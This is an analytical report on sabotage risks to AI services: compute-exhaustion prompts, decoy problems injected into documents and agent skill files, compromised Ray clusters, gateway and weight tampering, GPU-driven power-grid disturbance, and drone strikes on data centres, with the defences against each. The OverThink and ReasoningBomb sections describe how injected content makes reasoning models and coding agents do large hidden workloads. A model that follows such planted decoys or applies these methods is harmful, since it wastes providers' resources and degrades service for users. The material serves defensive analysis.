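Such an attack disrupted the social network Bluesky for about 24 hours in August 2026, according to TechRadar's *Bluesky reveals recent outage was caused by major DDoS attack* (2026). A group that researchers link to Iran claimed responsibility for it and for a similar attack on GitHub, where many developers keep their code. The researchers think the group hired a commercial attack service, which would have required little technical skill.

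Providers defend against floods of requests by filtering traffic, limiting each user's request rate, and keeping spare capacity. These defences are designed for high volumes, so they can miss an attacker who sends only a few requests that each take a lot of computation.

### Requests that cost more than they seem to

*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks that make a model do far more computation than it would for an ordinary request of the same size. Reasoning models are an obvious target because they write out their working before they answer. A short question can lead to tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning, all of which the provider has to compute.

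Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, trained a model to write short puzzles that cause very long responses. They tried puzzles of up to 256 tokens on ten models, including commercial ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The average response was 18,759 tokens long. In a separate timing test on an eight-GPU server, seven increasingly strong prompts raised the response time from 23 to 191 seconds.

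A filter that looked for unnatural text and used another model as a judge caught only 1.6% of the attacks, because the puzzles resemble legitimate hard problems. The same ten models used an average of 11,926 tokens on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and only about 1.6 times as many on the specially written puzzles. An attacker could therefore do much of the damage with a list of competition problems.

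The effect on other users depends on how many requests are hostile and how much each one costs. If a fraction f of requests is hostile and each takes a times as long as an ordinary one, then

hostile share of computing time = f × a / (f × a + 1 − f)

Liu and colleagues simulated a server on which 10% of requests were hostile, and varied the maximum length of a response.

| Maximum response (tokens) | Ordinary requests per minute, no attack | Ordinary requests per minute, under attack | Fall | Hostile share of computing time |
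|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 9.65 | 6.90 | 28.5% | 27.4% |
| 8K | 8.69 | 5.73 | 34.1% | 43.0% |
| 16K | 7.89 | 4.36 | 44.7% | 57.2% |
| 32K | 8.52 | 4.28 | 49.8% | 64.3% |

According to the formula, a hostile request took about 16 times as long as an ordinary one under the 32K limit but only 3.4 times as long under the 4K limit. A lower limit therefore makes the attack much less effective, but it also cuts off responses to honest users, since the average AIME response was about three times longer than 4K tokens.

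The simulation probably overstates the harm to a commercial service. Its server handled one request at a time, whereas commercial servers process many together. The ordinary requests were short factual questions, which made the hostile ones look especially time-consuming. The results are also noisy. If hostile requests took 64.3% of the time, ordinary traffic should have fallen by about 64%, not 49.8%.

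Gu and colleagues suggest giving each request a work budget. They stress that the budget must limit the work entering a resource-intensive stage, because limiting that stage's output comes too late. For a reasoning model, limiting the length of the visible answer is therefore not enough, because the model reasons before it writes the answer.

Providers can also limit the tokens each account uses instead of the number of requests. Requests that need more computation then count more toward the limit, but this restricts honest customers with hard problems, and an attacker can get around it by opening more accounts.

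### Decoys in material the model reads

An attacker doesn't need an account if the model reads web pages or files that the attacker can edit. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) hid decoy problems in such material, mostly long step-by-step calculations, and gave the model a reason to solve them without mentioning them in its answer. The user gets a normal answer to their question, but the model has done a large amount of unrelated work.

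The largest increase was on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. OpenAI's o1 went from about 160 reasoning tokens per question to 7,440, or 46 times as many, and still answered every question correctly. The multiple is large mainly because the questions were so easy that o1 normally needed few tokens to answer them. Across five kinds of task, o1 used between 7,150 and 7,710 reasoning tokens under attack, so the increase was only sixfold on tasks that already needed more than 1,000. The study did not measure delay, but if o1 generated 100 tokens a second, the extra reasoning on a SQuAD question would take about 73 seconds.

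In a later revision of the paper, the researchers also tested coding agents, which write and run programs with little supervision. They put decoys in "skill" files, which tell an agent how to do a particular kind of task. Reasoning tokens rose 2.8-fold in Anthropic's Claude Code and 12.7-fold in OpenCode, an open-source agent running the Kimi K2.6 model. Every program still passed its tests, so a developer who checked only the finished code would not have noticed.

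These attacks don't always transfer between settings. When Kumar and colleagues tried ReasoningBomb on o1, it increased reasoning by only 12%.

Three commercial or open-source products for detecting malicious prompts missed the decoys. The researchers then tested two ways of cleaning the material before the model read it. For this test they used a set of harder reasoning questions, which the model normally answered with 60% accuracy.

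- Having another model filter out irrelevant text stopped decoys tailored to the document, but accuracy fell to 30% or 40% (the paper gives both figures). With general-purpose decoys, the filter left the extra reasoning in place and accuracy fell to zero.
- Having another model paraphrase the text stopped the general-purpose decoys, with 50% accuracy. Tailored decoys still increased reasoning by half, and accuracy was 40%.

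Paraphrasing worked better than the paper's phrase "largely ineffective" suggests, though it requires an extra model call for every document. The accuracy figures warrant caution because, for unclear reasons, the attack raised accuracy from 60% to 100% with no defence in place.

Token limits can hurt innocent users here, because the decoy uses up their allowance. Kumar and colleagues warn that users may pay for incomplete or empty answers. Their more promising idea is to set the reasoning budget from the user's question alone, before the model reads anything an outsider could have written, but a simple question about a complicated document may then get too small a budget.

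### Exposed clusters and the gateway

An attacker who controls the software that runs the models can do more than slow them down. The ShadowRay attacks exploited Ray, an open-source framework that spreads AI jobs across a cluster. Ray's job interface accepts commands without checking who sent them because its maintainers intend it only for tightly controlled networks, but many users connect it to the internet.

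Oligo Security, a company that sells protection against such attacks, revealed the first campaign in March 2024. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign by different attackers. By then, Oligo's scans found more than 200,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand, although some were traps that researchers had set for attackers.

The attackers mainly wanted to mine cryptocurrency. They used Ray's own scheduling functions to start mining software on every machine in a cluster, and they killed rival miners and sometimes the owner's jobs. To avoid notice, they typically took only about 60% of the processors and hid their GPU use, so Ray's display showed the GPUs as idle. They also stole database passwords and used some machines to flood other websites with traffic.

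Renting one of the compromised clusters would have cost more than $3 million a year. If the miners had used 60% of it for a year, the owner would have lost about $1.8 million worth of computing. The miners depended on the cluster for income, so they had a reason to keep it running, but a saboteur with the same access would not. One server was connected to a 240-gigabyte archive of source code, models and datasets. The campaigns are good evidence that outsiders can get the access needed for sabotage, but not that anyone has used it to damage models.

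Killing the mining software was not enough to recover, because infected machines downloaded the attackers' code again every 15 minutes. Preventing an infection is much easier than removing one. Lumelsky and Elbaz recommend keeping Ray behind a firewall and requiring a login for its control panel.

The gateway is another shared point of failure. Guo and Tomlinson describe AI gateways that choose a server for each request, balance the load, count tokens, enforce rate limits and filter content. An intruder there would not need access to a GPU to drop requests, remove rate limits or send users to the wrong model.

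An accident at OpenAI gives some idea of the possible scale. On 3 September 2026, an outage hit 15 parts of ChatGPT and four of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. According to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*, OpenAI blamed a routing error and said it had fixed the problem within about an hour. OpenAI gave few details, so the fault may not have been in a gateway. Operators can limit the damage from a compromised gateway by requiring a second person to approve changes to its settings and by enforcing work limits on the model servers too.

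### Altered or replaced weights

An intruder who wants the service to keep running but give worse answers can tamper with the deployed weights. A checksum will catch a change to the stored file but not one made in memory, such as a GPU bit flip.

The intruder could instead leave the weights alone and change the setting that determines which model the servers load. The original file would still match its checksum, but customers would be using a different model. Guo and Tomlinson recommend that a person approve each model before it goes live, mainly to prevent accidental releases. To stop an intruder as well, the servers would have to load only weights with a valid signature from the approval process. This slows urgent updates, and it doesn't help if the approved model already contains a backdoor.

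Changing only one replica would be harder to notice. If one replica in 50 falls from 90% accuracy to 60%, the service's average accuracy falls by only 0.6 points. Operators therefore need to test replicas individually.

### When agents depend on the model

A person whose chatbot stops working can often wait or do the task another way, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. An outage can also affect companies that rely on other providers' models. During the September outage, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok failed at about the same time as ChatGPT, and the coding tool Cursor blamed its problems on Claude and Grok.

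An unnoticed loss of quality can do more harm than an outage, because the agent keeps working. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 20-step task without error about 82% of the time. If the rate per step falls to 97%, that drops to about 54%. Agents that check and correct their work will do better, but a loss of two percentage points per step can still cause many tasks to fail.

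### Fallback models

Users can prepare for outages by arranging to switch to another company's model. If each of two services is unavailable 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year, and their failures are independent, both will be down for about 13 minutes a year.

The September outage shows why it is risky to assume that providers fail independently. A customer using Claude with Grok as the fallback could have lost both. At 13 minutes a year, shared failures would take more than four years to add up to one hour. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that the providers had identified no common cause, and there was no public evidence of an attack. SpaceX blamed Grok's failure on an outage at its computing centre in Memphis.

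Switching to another model from the same provider can also help. Republic World's *Global AI Blackout* reports that at one point Anthropic listed only Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as still affected, while its other models had recovered. This fallback is easier to set up but will not help if the provider's login system or gateway fails.

Either kind of fallback costs money before anyone needs it. The customer has to test every important task on the second model and keep testing as both models change. Using another company also means trusting it with the same data. A provider that keeps its own model at a second site has another copy of the weights to protect from theft.

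If a service automatically switches to a weaker model when overloaded, an attacker might also overload it on purpose to trigger the switch. Users would then get lower-quality output instead of an outage, and may not notice unless the service tells them. For an agent with access to important systems, stopping may be safer than continuing with the weaker model.

### Continuous quality tests

Operators can check for subtle damage by regularly sending questions with known answers to the live service. Detecting a small drop in accuracy takes many questions. If a model normally gets 90% right, a test of 100 questions has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so a 3-point drop could easily be chance. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 0.95 points, so the same drop would be unlikely to be chance.

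A test of 1,000 questions costs $20 at 2,000 tokens per answer and $10 per million tokens, the price Kumar and colleagues give for GPT-5. Running it every hour would cost about $175,000 a year. Testing individual replicas for severe damage can be much cheaper. Thirty questions, costing 60 cents, should be enough to find a replica whose score has dropped 30 points.

Tests that score only the answers would miss the decoy attacks, which leave the answers correct, so operators also need to record how long each request takes and how many tokens it uses. An intruder in the gateway might recognise the test questions and send them to an undamaged model, so the tests should come from ordinary-looking accounts and the questions should change often. Writing and checking new questions may cost more than the computing needed to run the tests.

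## Power, cooling and physical attacks on data centres

A data centre needs continuous power, and it needs continuous cooling because its chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. An attacker who interrupts power or cooling can stop every model on the site without damaging a server. A clean copy of the weights and good quality tests don't help while the site has no electricity.

### How a site stops with its servers intact

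Electricity passes through a chain of equipment between the grid and a chip. Transformers lower its voltage. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) conditions the current, and its batteries supply power during an outage until the site's generators start. Distribution units divide the power among the racks, and a power supply in each server converts it to the low voltage that chips need. Large sites usually have two complete chains (Ji, Pan and Xu, *Bit2Watt*, 2026), so one broken part should not stop them.

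Servers overheat quickly when cooling stops. Suppose 1 megawatt of servers stands in a room with 1,000 cubic metres of air. Warming a cubic metre of air by one degree Celsius takes about 1.2 kilojoules, so without cooling the air would warm by roughly 0.8 degrees a second, or 20 degrees in 24 seconds. In a real room, walls and equipment absorb some of the heat and slow the warming, but the servers would probably still have to shut down within minutes.

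Both systems depend on operational technology, including the controllers that open breakers, charge batteries and run pumps and fans. Researchers found vulnerabilities in power and cooling equipment from Vertiv and Trane, which the manufacturers fixed before publication. TechRadar's *A single cyber incident can lead to physical disruption* explains that restarting a server does not repair a compromised UPS, and that a hijacked cooling controller could make whole server rooms shut down automatically to avoid permanent damage. Having two power chains protects well against a broken part, but not against a flaw in software that both chains use.

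If the attack changes only a controller's software, engineers may be able to reload it in hours, but a destroyed transformer has to be replaced with one from a factory. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America’s Superintelligence Project*, a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, found that many critical data-centre components were on back-order for several years. Chinese companies dominate the supply of some of them, and Harris and Harris expect China to delay deliveries if it is racing the United States to build advanced AI. A shortage would lengthen repairs whatever its cause.

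An attacker can also target the electricity grid. Krejsa, in *Securing the Race for AI, Powering the Race for the Future*, calls the grid the strategic chokepoint for AI and writes that Chinese operatives have already got into the US grid to prepare for disruption in a conflict. He cites a 2019 government audit that found only 10 to 20% of the US electricity system was under federal cybersecurity oversight. Generators can keep a data centre running through a short blackout, but they need continued fuel deliveries to last through a long one.

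### Using rented GPUs to disturb the power supply

In July 2026, Ji and colleagues described an attack on the power supply that uses ordinary computing jobs. The attacker rents many GPUs in one data centre and makes them switch together between heavy work and almost none, so the site's power demand swings rapidly. A paying customer could do this without "hijacking cloud accounts", the method given in the full headline of Fadilpašić (2026), *Experts warn hackers could shut down entire power grids*. At the rental prices Ji and colleagues quote, 1,000 GPUs would cost at most about $3,000 an hour.

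The researchers built two versions and measured them on six models of NVIDIA card. The first, a purpose-built program, made a card's power draw swing up to 6,000 times a second. The second hid the swings inside the training of a language model. It was harder to control and produced fewer swings, 1,200 to 3,000 a second, but they were larger, up to 355 watts per card.

The swings could do harm in two ways. First, a server's power supply is designed to keep its power draw constant. Power is voltage multiplied by current, so if the voltage falls from 225 to 195 volts, the current has to rise by 15%, which pulls the voltage down further. Tests on a cluster of about 100 GPUs confirmed that the power draw stays nearly constant, changing by only about 1% when the voltage changed by more than 10%.

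The other danger comes from inverters, the electronic converters that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid. Their control systems respond strongly to disturbances at certain frequencies, so a swing at one of those frequencies could grow instead of dying away.

Ji and colleagues simulated a local grid with a load of 1 megawatt, about a quarter of it from GPUs. They measured how far the current departed from a clean wave using total harmonic distortion:

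THD = √(I₂² + I₃² + I₄² + …) / I₁

Here I₁ is the current at the grid's normal frequency, and the other terms are currents at multiples of that frequency. With 1,000 GPUs under attack and 90% of the supply coming through inverters, the distortion reached 46.8%, compared with a guideline of 13%. Oscillations in the simulated grid also grew over time. With only 10% of the supply coming through inverters, the distortion was still 19.6%.

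By the researchers' own measure, distortion of 46.8% raises the total current by about 10% (the square root of 1 + 0.468²) and the heating in a wire by about 22%. That could wear out equipment, but it is milder than the researchers suggest when they interpret the figure to mean that nearly half the current does no useful work. Their example of a safety relay cutting the power in about two seconds assumes that the current doubles.

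The simulation also assumes that every GPU switches at exactly the same moment. Ji and colleagues estimate that typical timing errors of 100 microseconds would weaken an attack at 2,000 swings a second by about 20%. At 5,000 swings a second, the same errors would cancel about 99% of the effect, because at any moment almost as many GPUs would be switching up as down. They suggest using more GPUs to compensate, but at 5,000 swings a second the attacker would need about 100 times as many.

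The formula for the simulated load, as printed, also makes demand swing between 250 and minus 150 kilowatts, which would mean the GPUs sometimes fed power back into the grid. The simulation models its GPUs on the RTX 3090, whose power draw swung by 204 watts in the tests, so demand from 1,000 of them would swing by about 204 kilowatts, roughly half the 400 kilowatts the formula gives. Unless the formula is misprinted, the results overstate the danger.

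The physical experiment was much smaller, using six GPUs and some household appliances on an 8-kilowatt test grid. The servers' power supplies absorbed most of the fastest swings. The UPS turned part of the disturbance into slower distortion, and the ripple in its internal voltage rose from 0.45% to 2.82%, above the recommended limit. The results are good evidence that a customer's program can disturb a UPS, but the experiment didn't shut anything down.

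The prediction of large blackouts has the weakest support. In a simulation of the European transmission grid, a local disturbance spread until 81% of the load had lost power, but that disturbance equalled 2% of the grid's total load. On a 300-gigawatt grid, that would be 6 gigawatts, 24,000 times the GPU load in the local simulation.

Later work supports the general concern. *Rented Oscillations* (2026) points out that machines rented across a region can act on the grid as a single load, and cites sustained oscillations from a data centre on the US utility Dominion Energy's system. A data centre can therefore disturb a real grid even when nobody there intends it. Attackers who can only send requests to a model have less control. According to *AIDC Microgrid Vulnerability Assessment Under Computing-Power Coordinated Attacks* (2026), inputs designed to waste computation increase a site's energy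 use, but hardware limits constrain the rise in peak power.

Operators could easily miss the fast swings. Following 2,000 swings a second takes more than 4,000 readings a second. In the *Bit2Watt* tests, the rack-level monitor took one reading a second and the server-level monitor took 1,000. Dedicated sensors on the power lines detected the attack much more reliably. Batteries, supercapacitors and filters can also absorb swings before they reach the grid. Like defences against Rowhammer, these precautions matter most where strangers rent GPUs.

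### The $20,000 claim

A physical attack may not require access to the computers. The best-known estimate of what one could cost comes from Harris and Harris, who toured an AI data centre with former US special forces operators in November 2024. One operator judged that an attacker who had the necessary parts could destroy a key component for less than $20,000. Harris and Harris asked the site's head of security how long recovery would take, and he answered, "A year? Six months at least." From this, they concluded that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion site out of action for more than six months.

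If a $20,000 attack can idle a $2 billion data centre for six months, the owner loses far more than the attacker spends. An owner who writes off the $2 billion evenly over five years would lose about $200 million, or 10,000 times the cost of the attack. The real loss would be smaller because some of the money went into a building that will last longer than five years, but even a tenth of that figure would be 1,000 times what the attacker spent.

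Outsiders cannot check the claim, because the published report blacks out the method and the component. The remaining public evidence is two expert estimates for a single site, one of the cost and one of the recovery time. Nobody tested the attack, and the public text doesn't show whether $20,000 would cover reconnaissance, labour or failed attempts. Perrigo's TIME article *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* adds that Harris and Harris had heard of a real attack on one component at a similar site. The attack failed, but success would have closed the site for months. They did not name the site or the component.

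The weakness may also be temporary. One of the operators said that simple, cheap additions to a building could block the least expensive versions of the attack, so the estimate may no longer apply to sites with these additions.

Damaged data centres stayed shut for over six months after the strikes of 2026, which supports the estimated recovery time. The strikes are weaker evidence for the estimated price, because the attackers were states at war using military drones.

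### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates that belonged to Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). A strike near a third AWS site, in Bahrain, damaged it too. *Podatkovni centri so nova tarča v vojaških spopadih*, an article in the Slovenian daily Delo, calls this the first deliberate wartime attack on a large data centre, but notes that Iran may not have been aiming at the Bahrain site. Days after Iran warned that it might target US companies in the Gulf, its Revolutionary Guards also claimed an attack on an AWS building in Bahrain, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility*.

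AWS at first reported only that "objects" had struck one site and started a fire. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* quotes its notice that the fire department had shut off both the mains power and the generators. The generators were meant to keep the site running if the grid failed, but they could not help once firefighters needed the electricity off. AWS soon confirmed the drone strikes and reported structural damage, disrupted power, and water damage from firefighting in a statement quoted by w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war*.

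AWS divides each region into availability zones with separate power, cooling and networks, so that the region can survive losing one zone. The strikes badly impaired two of the three zones in the UAE. According to Red Hat's *AWS Outage* (2026), the software company, which runs services on AWS, was telling customers at 13:37 UTC on 2 March to move their work to another zone. By 17:52 it was telling them to restore from backups in another region, ideally in Europe.

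AWS's Bahrain region failed more slowly, losing one zone in March and a second in April, which took the whole region offline. After the first failure, AWS started recommending that customers leave, and most did so before the second, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

On 15 September, AWS said that it could not restore data held only in one UAE zone, mec1-az2, or only in the Bahrain region. The Bahrain loss covers the whole region, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026), although some accounts describe the losses in the two countries as two facilities. AWS was still trying to recover the other two UAE zones. It promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, so the outage there will probably last at least nine months.

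### Why the spare zones did not help

Like fallback models, spare zones are reliable only if they fail independently. If each of three zones is down for a fraction p of the time, at least two will be down together for about

3 × p²

of the time. At p = 0.1%, or about nine hours a year, that comes to 95 seconds a year. Now suppose there is also a 1% chance each year of an attack that disables two zones for six months. This adds an average of 44 hours a year, about 1,700 times as much. The 1% is illustrative, but even at a hundredth of that, the attack would account for most of the risk. Making each zone more reliable against ordinary faults would barely reduce it.

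Attackers can also time the failures, hitting several zones in one night or waiting until customers have moved to the surviving zone and then hitting that. Zones in a region have to be fairly close together to exchange data quickly, which puts them within range of the same drones. Repairs at two damaged sites may also require the same scarce transformer. AWS acknowledged in its September update, quoted by The Times of Israel, that the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand".

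A backup in a second region gives little protection if the same enemy can reach it. By April, a customer with a main system in the UAE and a backup in Bahrain would have had two badly damaged zones in the UAE and no service in Bahrain.

### The threat to Stargate UAE

The UAE had planned a 5-gigawatt AI data-centre complex in Abu Dhabi, one of the largest in the world. OpenAI was to be the first tenant of the campus, known as Stargate UAE, and eventually take a fifth of it. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that OpenAI had not yet signed a lease and that the deal seemed to have stalled, according to an excerpt reposted as *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026).

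Iran has explicitly threatened the campus. Reuters reported in September that the UAE was revising the project and considering dispersed, underground and blast-resistant buildings. In October, Iran's security chief said that data centres and the undersea cables serving them would be targets if fighting resumed, according to *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, Connor Martin's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. Iran may therefore have affected the construction of AI capacity without hitting the site, although the reports do not show that the attacks are why OpenAI has not signed.

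### Strikes in Ukraine and Russia

Russia and Ukraine began striking each other's data centres in the autumn. The table lists the strikes in order. For strikes by Russia, it relies mainly on CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026), a Russian news report based on statements from Russia's defence ministry.

| Date (2026) | Attacker | Target | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Russia | De Novo, New-Telco and United DC data centres | No details of damage |
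| 23 September | Russia | MiroHost, Kyiv | Site destroyed, about one customer in 20 affected |
| Late September | Russia | Vodafone and Omega Telecom data centres in Kyiv, the Kyivstar office and the Parkovy telecoms centre | Trouble at several internet and hosting companies after the last two |
| Early October | Russia | UkrSibbank data centre, Kyiv | No details of damage |
| October | Ukraine | Three Yandex data centres, including Kaluga and Vladimir | Disruption to email, payments and navigation |
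| Mid-October | Ukraine | Sberbank data centre | Bank reported normal service |
| 2 December | Russia | Data centre in Dnipro | Extent of damage not disclosed |

A hosting company can lose a data centre and still serve most of its customers. Stokel-Walker, in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів*, a Scientific American article in Ukrainian translation, reports that when a strike destroyed the site of the Ukrainian company MiroHost, about 95% of its customers were unaffected. MiroHost had already reserved capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia.

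Yandex runs search, cloud and many everyday services in Russia, so the strikes on its data centres disrupted much more than the sites themselves. One attack knocked parts of its 63-megawatt Kaluga campus offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. DCD's *Third strike on Yandex data center in Russia* reports that Vladimir was the third Yandex site hit.

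Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, confirmed an attack on its data centre at Balakovo but said all its services were running normally, according to TechRadar's *Russland ønsker å kamuflere datasentre for å beskytte dem mot bombing*. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the site as still under construction, which would explain why the bank's services were unaffected.

The strikes left Russia short of data-centre capacity. TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* reports that October's attacks also affected sites linked to the internet company VK and the tax service. Almost 90% of the country's cloud capacity was already in use, and Moscow had only about 50 megawatts of data-centre capacity to spare, less than the capacity of the Kaluga campus. President Putin ordered private data centres to set aside 10% of their capacity for the government to claim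 at 24 hours' notice. Some Russian companies started looking for backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus.

Russia's digital ministry also issued advice on protecting buildings, including drone nets, signal jammers, camouflage and underground construction. An investor quoted by TechRadar estimated that nets, sensors and duplicate connections would add 5 to 10% to the cost of a site, compared with losing 87% of its value in an attack. On those figures, protection that costs 10% is worthwhile if it has at least an 11.5% chance of preventing such a loss over the site's life. That seems likely for a major site within range of regular drone attacks, but not for most data centres elsewhere. Cheaper measures may be worthwhile in more places. Peter Judge of the Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, suggested to Stokel-Walker that operators shield generators and ventilation units.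 Shooting down or jamming a drone usually requires official permission, and some newer drones send no radio control signals to jam.

### What the strikes show about AI

Most of the sites hit in 2026 were general cloud, telecoms or banking facilities. None of the reports describes the destruction of a cluster training a frontier model. The clearest damage to AI was in Russia, where the three Yandex data centres held three supercomputers built with NVIDIA A100 chips. Export controls will make those chips hard for Russia to replace, and replacing them may be harder than repairing the buildings.

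The Council on Foreign Relations expects the Yandex strikes to have minimal effect on the global AI race because Russia is already far behind. It cites an estimate from a Kremlin-aligned university that Russia lags the United States and China by three to five years. This reasoning is plausible for Russia but does not apply to a strike on a leading developer. A country near the frontier has more to lose, although it may also have more clusters to fall back on.

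An attack would also affect an AI developer differently from most AWS customers. A bank's records change constantly and may exist in only one region, so the main danger is losing data. A developer can copy its finished weights and recent checkpoints elsewhere, at some added risk of theft, but it cannot easily replace tens of thousands of connected accelerators. Mint, in a summary of the Council's analysis, notes that spreading work over small sites near users cannot replace the large clusters that train advanced models. If a strike destroyed a cluster and no other was free, the training run would stop even if every checkpoint survived.

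Models in service are easier to move, because independent replicas can run on smaller groups of chips, but the remaining sites still need spare capacity. If a provider loses one of four equal sites, each of the other three has to handle a third more traffic. If all four were already at 90% of capacity, demand would exceed the remaining capacity by 20%, and the provider would have to turn users away or switch them to models that need less computing power.

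### When a data centre is a military objective

The laws of war allow an object to be attacked only if it is a military objective. Under Article 52 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, the object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol. Iran signed but never ratified it, although many states and lawyers regard the definition as customary law that binds every country.

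A commercial data centre would normally qualify as a military objective through its use. Russia's defence ministry used this reasoning when it said that the Dnipro site gave Ukraine's forces the internet access they needed to process intelligence and satellite images. It made similar claims about several sites in Kyiv. CNews reports the claims without independent evidence. Even if they are true, the attacks might not meet the second part of the test, because destroying a building offers little military advantage if the army's data and software are already running abroad.

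Attacking a military objective is still unlawful if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Cloud services make this hard to judge, because one building may serve an army, a hospital and thousands of shops. Lawyers also disagree about how much weight to give lost services, such as failed payments, when nothing outside the building is physically damaged. The protocol forbids reprisals against civilian objects, so retaliation is not a sufficient reason to attack them. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the Yandex strikes as retaliation, which may explain their timing but does not determine whether they were lawful.

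The test is especially hard to apply to AI training. A cluster running a model that selects targets already contributes to military action, while one training a general-purpose model might qualify through its "purpose", meaning its intended future use, if there were good evidence that the armed forces planned to use the model. The United States interprets the definition more broadly than many other countries and includes some economic assets that sustain a war effort. But the advantage from an attack must still be definite, and the hope of slowing a rival's general progress in AI would be hard to fit within that requirement.

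## Who would sabotage AI, and whether they can be deterred

The laws of war restrain governments that want others to see them as law-abiding. Other possible saboteurs are more likely to worry about prison, retaliation or wasted effort, and some may not worry about any of these.

Banerjee and Aarne think states are the most likely to tamper with AI models. They rate insiders and terrorist organisations as moderately likely and leave criminals off their main list. These ratings are judgements, not counts of incidents, and apply only to attacks on integrity. A ranking of who might cut a data centre's power or lock its files could be quite different.

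### States

A government might sabotage a rival's AI to weaken the rival's armed forces, slow its economy or stop it from taking the lead. The government can recruit employees, tamper with equipment being delivered to a site and pay for operations that last for years. It may also have zero-day exploits, which use software flaws the manufacturer doesn't yet know about.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, give three precedents for sabotaging a rival's military technology: Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, US and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and US cyber sabotage of North Korea's. They say such sabotage has typically happened in wartime, but only their first example took place during open war. The other two suggest that states will sabotage a programme in peacetime if they can do it covertly, but neither is a precedent for bombing a data centre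 in a country the attacker is at peace with.

According to Banerjee and Aarne, the main restraint on states is the risk of exposure, which could damage diplomatic relations and provoke retaliation. Zero-day exploits are also scarce, so a government may not want to use one on a low-priority target. An intelligence service that can read a developer's files also has a reason to hold back, because damaging a training run could cut off that continuing source of information. This last restraint would weaken in a crisis, when stopping the rival might matter more than watching it.

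### Insiders

An insider may work for a foreign government, act on a political belief or hold a grievance, as the ByteDance intern allegedly did. Insiders already have access and often know what the company monitors. Banerjee and Aarne single out junior engineers, who work directly on training data and weights without attracting much attention, and executives, who can override security controls and present unusual access as a business need.

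The main risk from executives is subversion. Someone whose wealth depends on a model has little reason to make it worse, but might want it to serve them secretly. A disgruntled engineer is a more plausible source of disruption.

The law should deter insiders more than it deters foreign states, because insiders usually live in the country where the company can sue them and the police can arrest them. Banerjee and Aarne say that the US Economic Espionage Act clearly covers cases involving a foreign government. In other cases, US prosecutors would probably use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no court that has tested it on an employee who subverted a model through authorised access. Severe penalties also matter less if the company can't tell who made a change, so good access records probably deter insiders as much as long prison sentences do.

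### Violent opponents of AI and data centres

Banerjee and Aarne's account of terrorism is mainly about organisations that fight the US military. These groups might try to bias widely used models or plant backdoors in military drones, but limited money and skill would push them towards crude methods such as poisoning public data. Better AI hacking tools could later give them abilities that only states have had.

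This account barely covers people who object to AI itself or to a data centre near their homes. They don't need to understand a model to damage the building where it runs. If Harris and Harris's $20,000 estimate is right, a small group could afford to disable a site, though untrained people might find the attack much harder than special forces operators would.

In *AI Sovereignty*, a study of how countries compete for control of AI, Clancy and Naugle (2026) note growing community resentment of AI and of the rapid construction of data centres. They warn that a foreign government could amplify this resentment with information operations against data centres and the electricity and water projects they need. Nearly all of the resulting opposition would be lawful protest, which isn't sabotage even if it stops a project. Strong fear of AI doesn't imply support for violence. Barnett and Scher of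 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, for example, expect the present course of AI development to end in human extinction, and they call for an international agreement to halt it.

The threat of prosecution and the risk of discrediting their own cause would deter many potential attackers, but may not deter someone who believes that everyone will soon die if work on AI continues. Barnett and Scher make a similar point about suicide terrorists, who are hard to punish afterwards. Against such people, operators have to rely on guards, barriers and spare equipment.

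### Criminals and extortion

Banerjee and Aarne consider a scheme in which criminals buy shares and then tamper with a model that investors rely on so that it favours those shares. The attacker couldn't predict how much the model would influence trading, would have to time the purchases correctly, might attract the attention of regulators, and could make more money from simpler financial crimes.

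The ShadowRay attacks partly support this view, since the cryptocurrency miners had more to gain from keeping the clusters running than from wrecking them.

Extortion is different because the criminal earns money from the disruption itself. Banerjee and Aarne name ransomware as one of the crimes that pay better than tampering, so their argument is no reason to expect criminals to leave an AI developer's systems running. How much a criminal could demand depends on what the victim would lose by refusing:

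highest sensible payment = q × (loss without the key − loss with it)

Suppose an extortionist locks every checkpoint on the last day of a training run the size of Llama 3's. The developer would lose about 21 million GPU-hours, worth $42 million at $2 each. If there is an even chance that the key restores everything, paying up to $21 million could make financial sense. If the developer has a clean offline checkpoint that is one day old, refusing would lose only about $800,000 of computing, and at the same odds it could make sense to pay at most about $400,000. Either way, the developer also has to remove the intruder and bear the cost of the delay.

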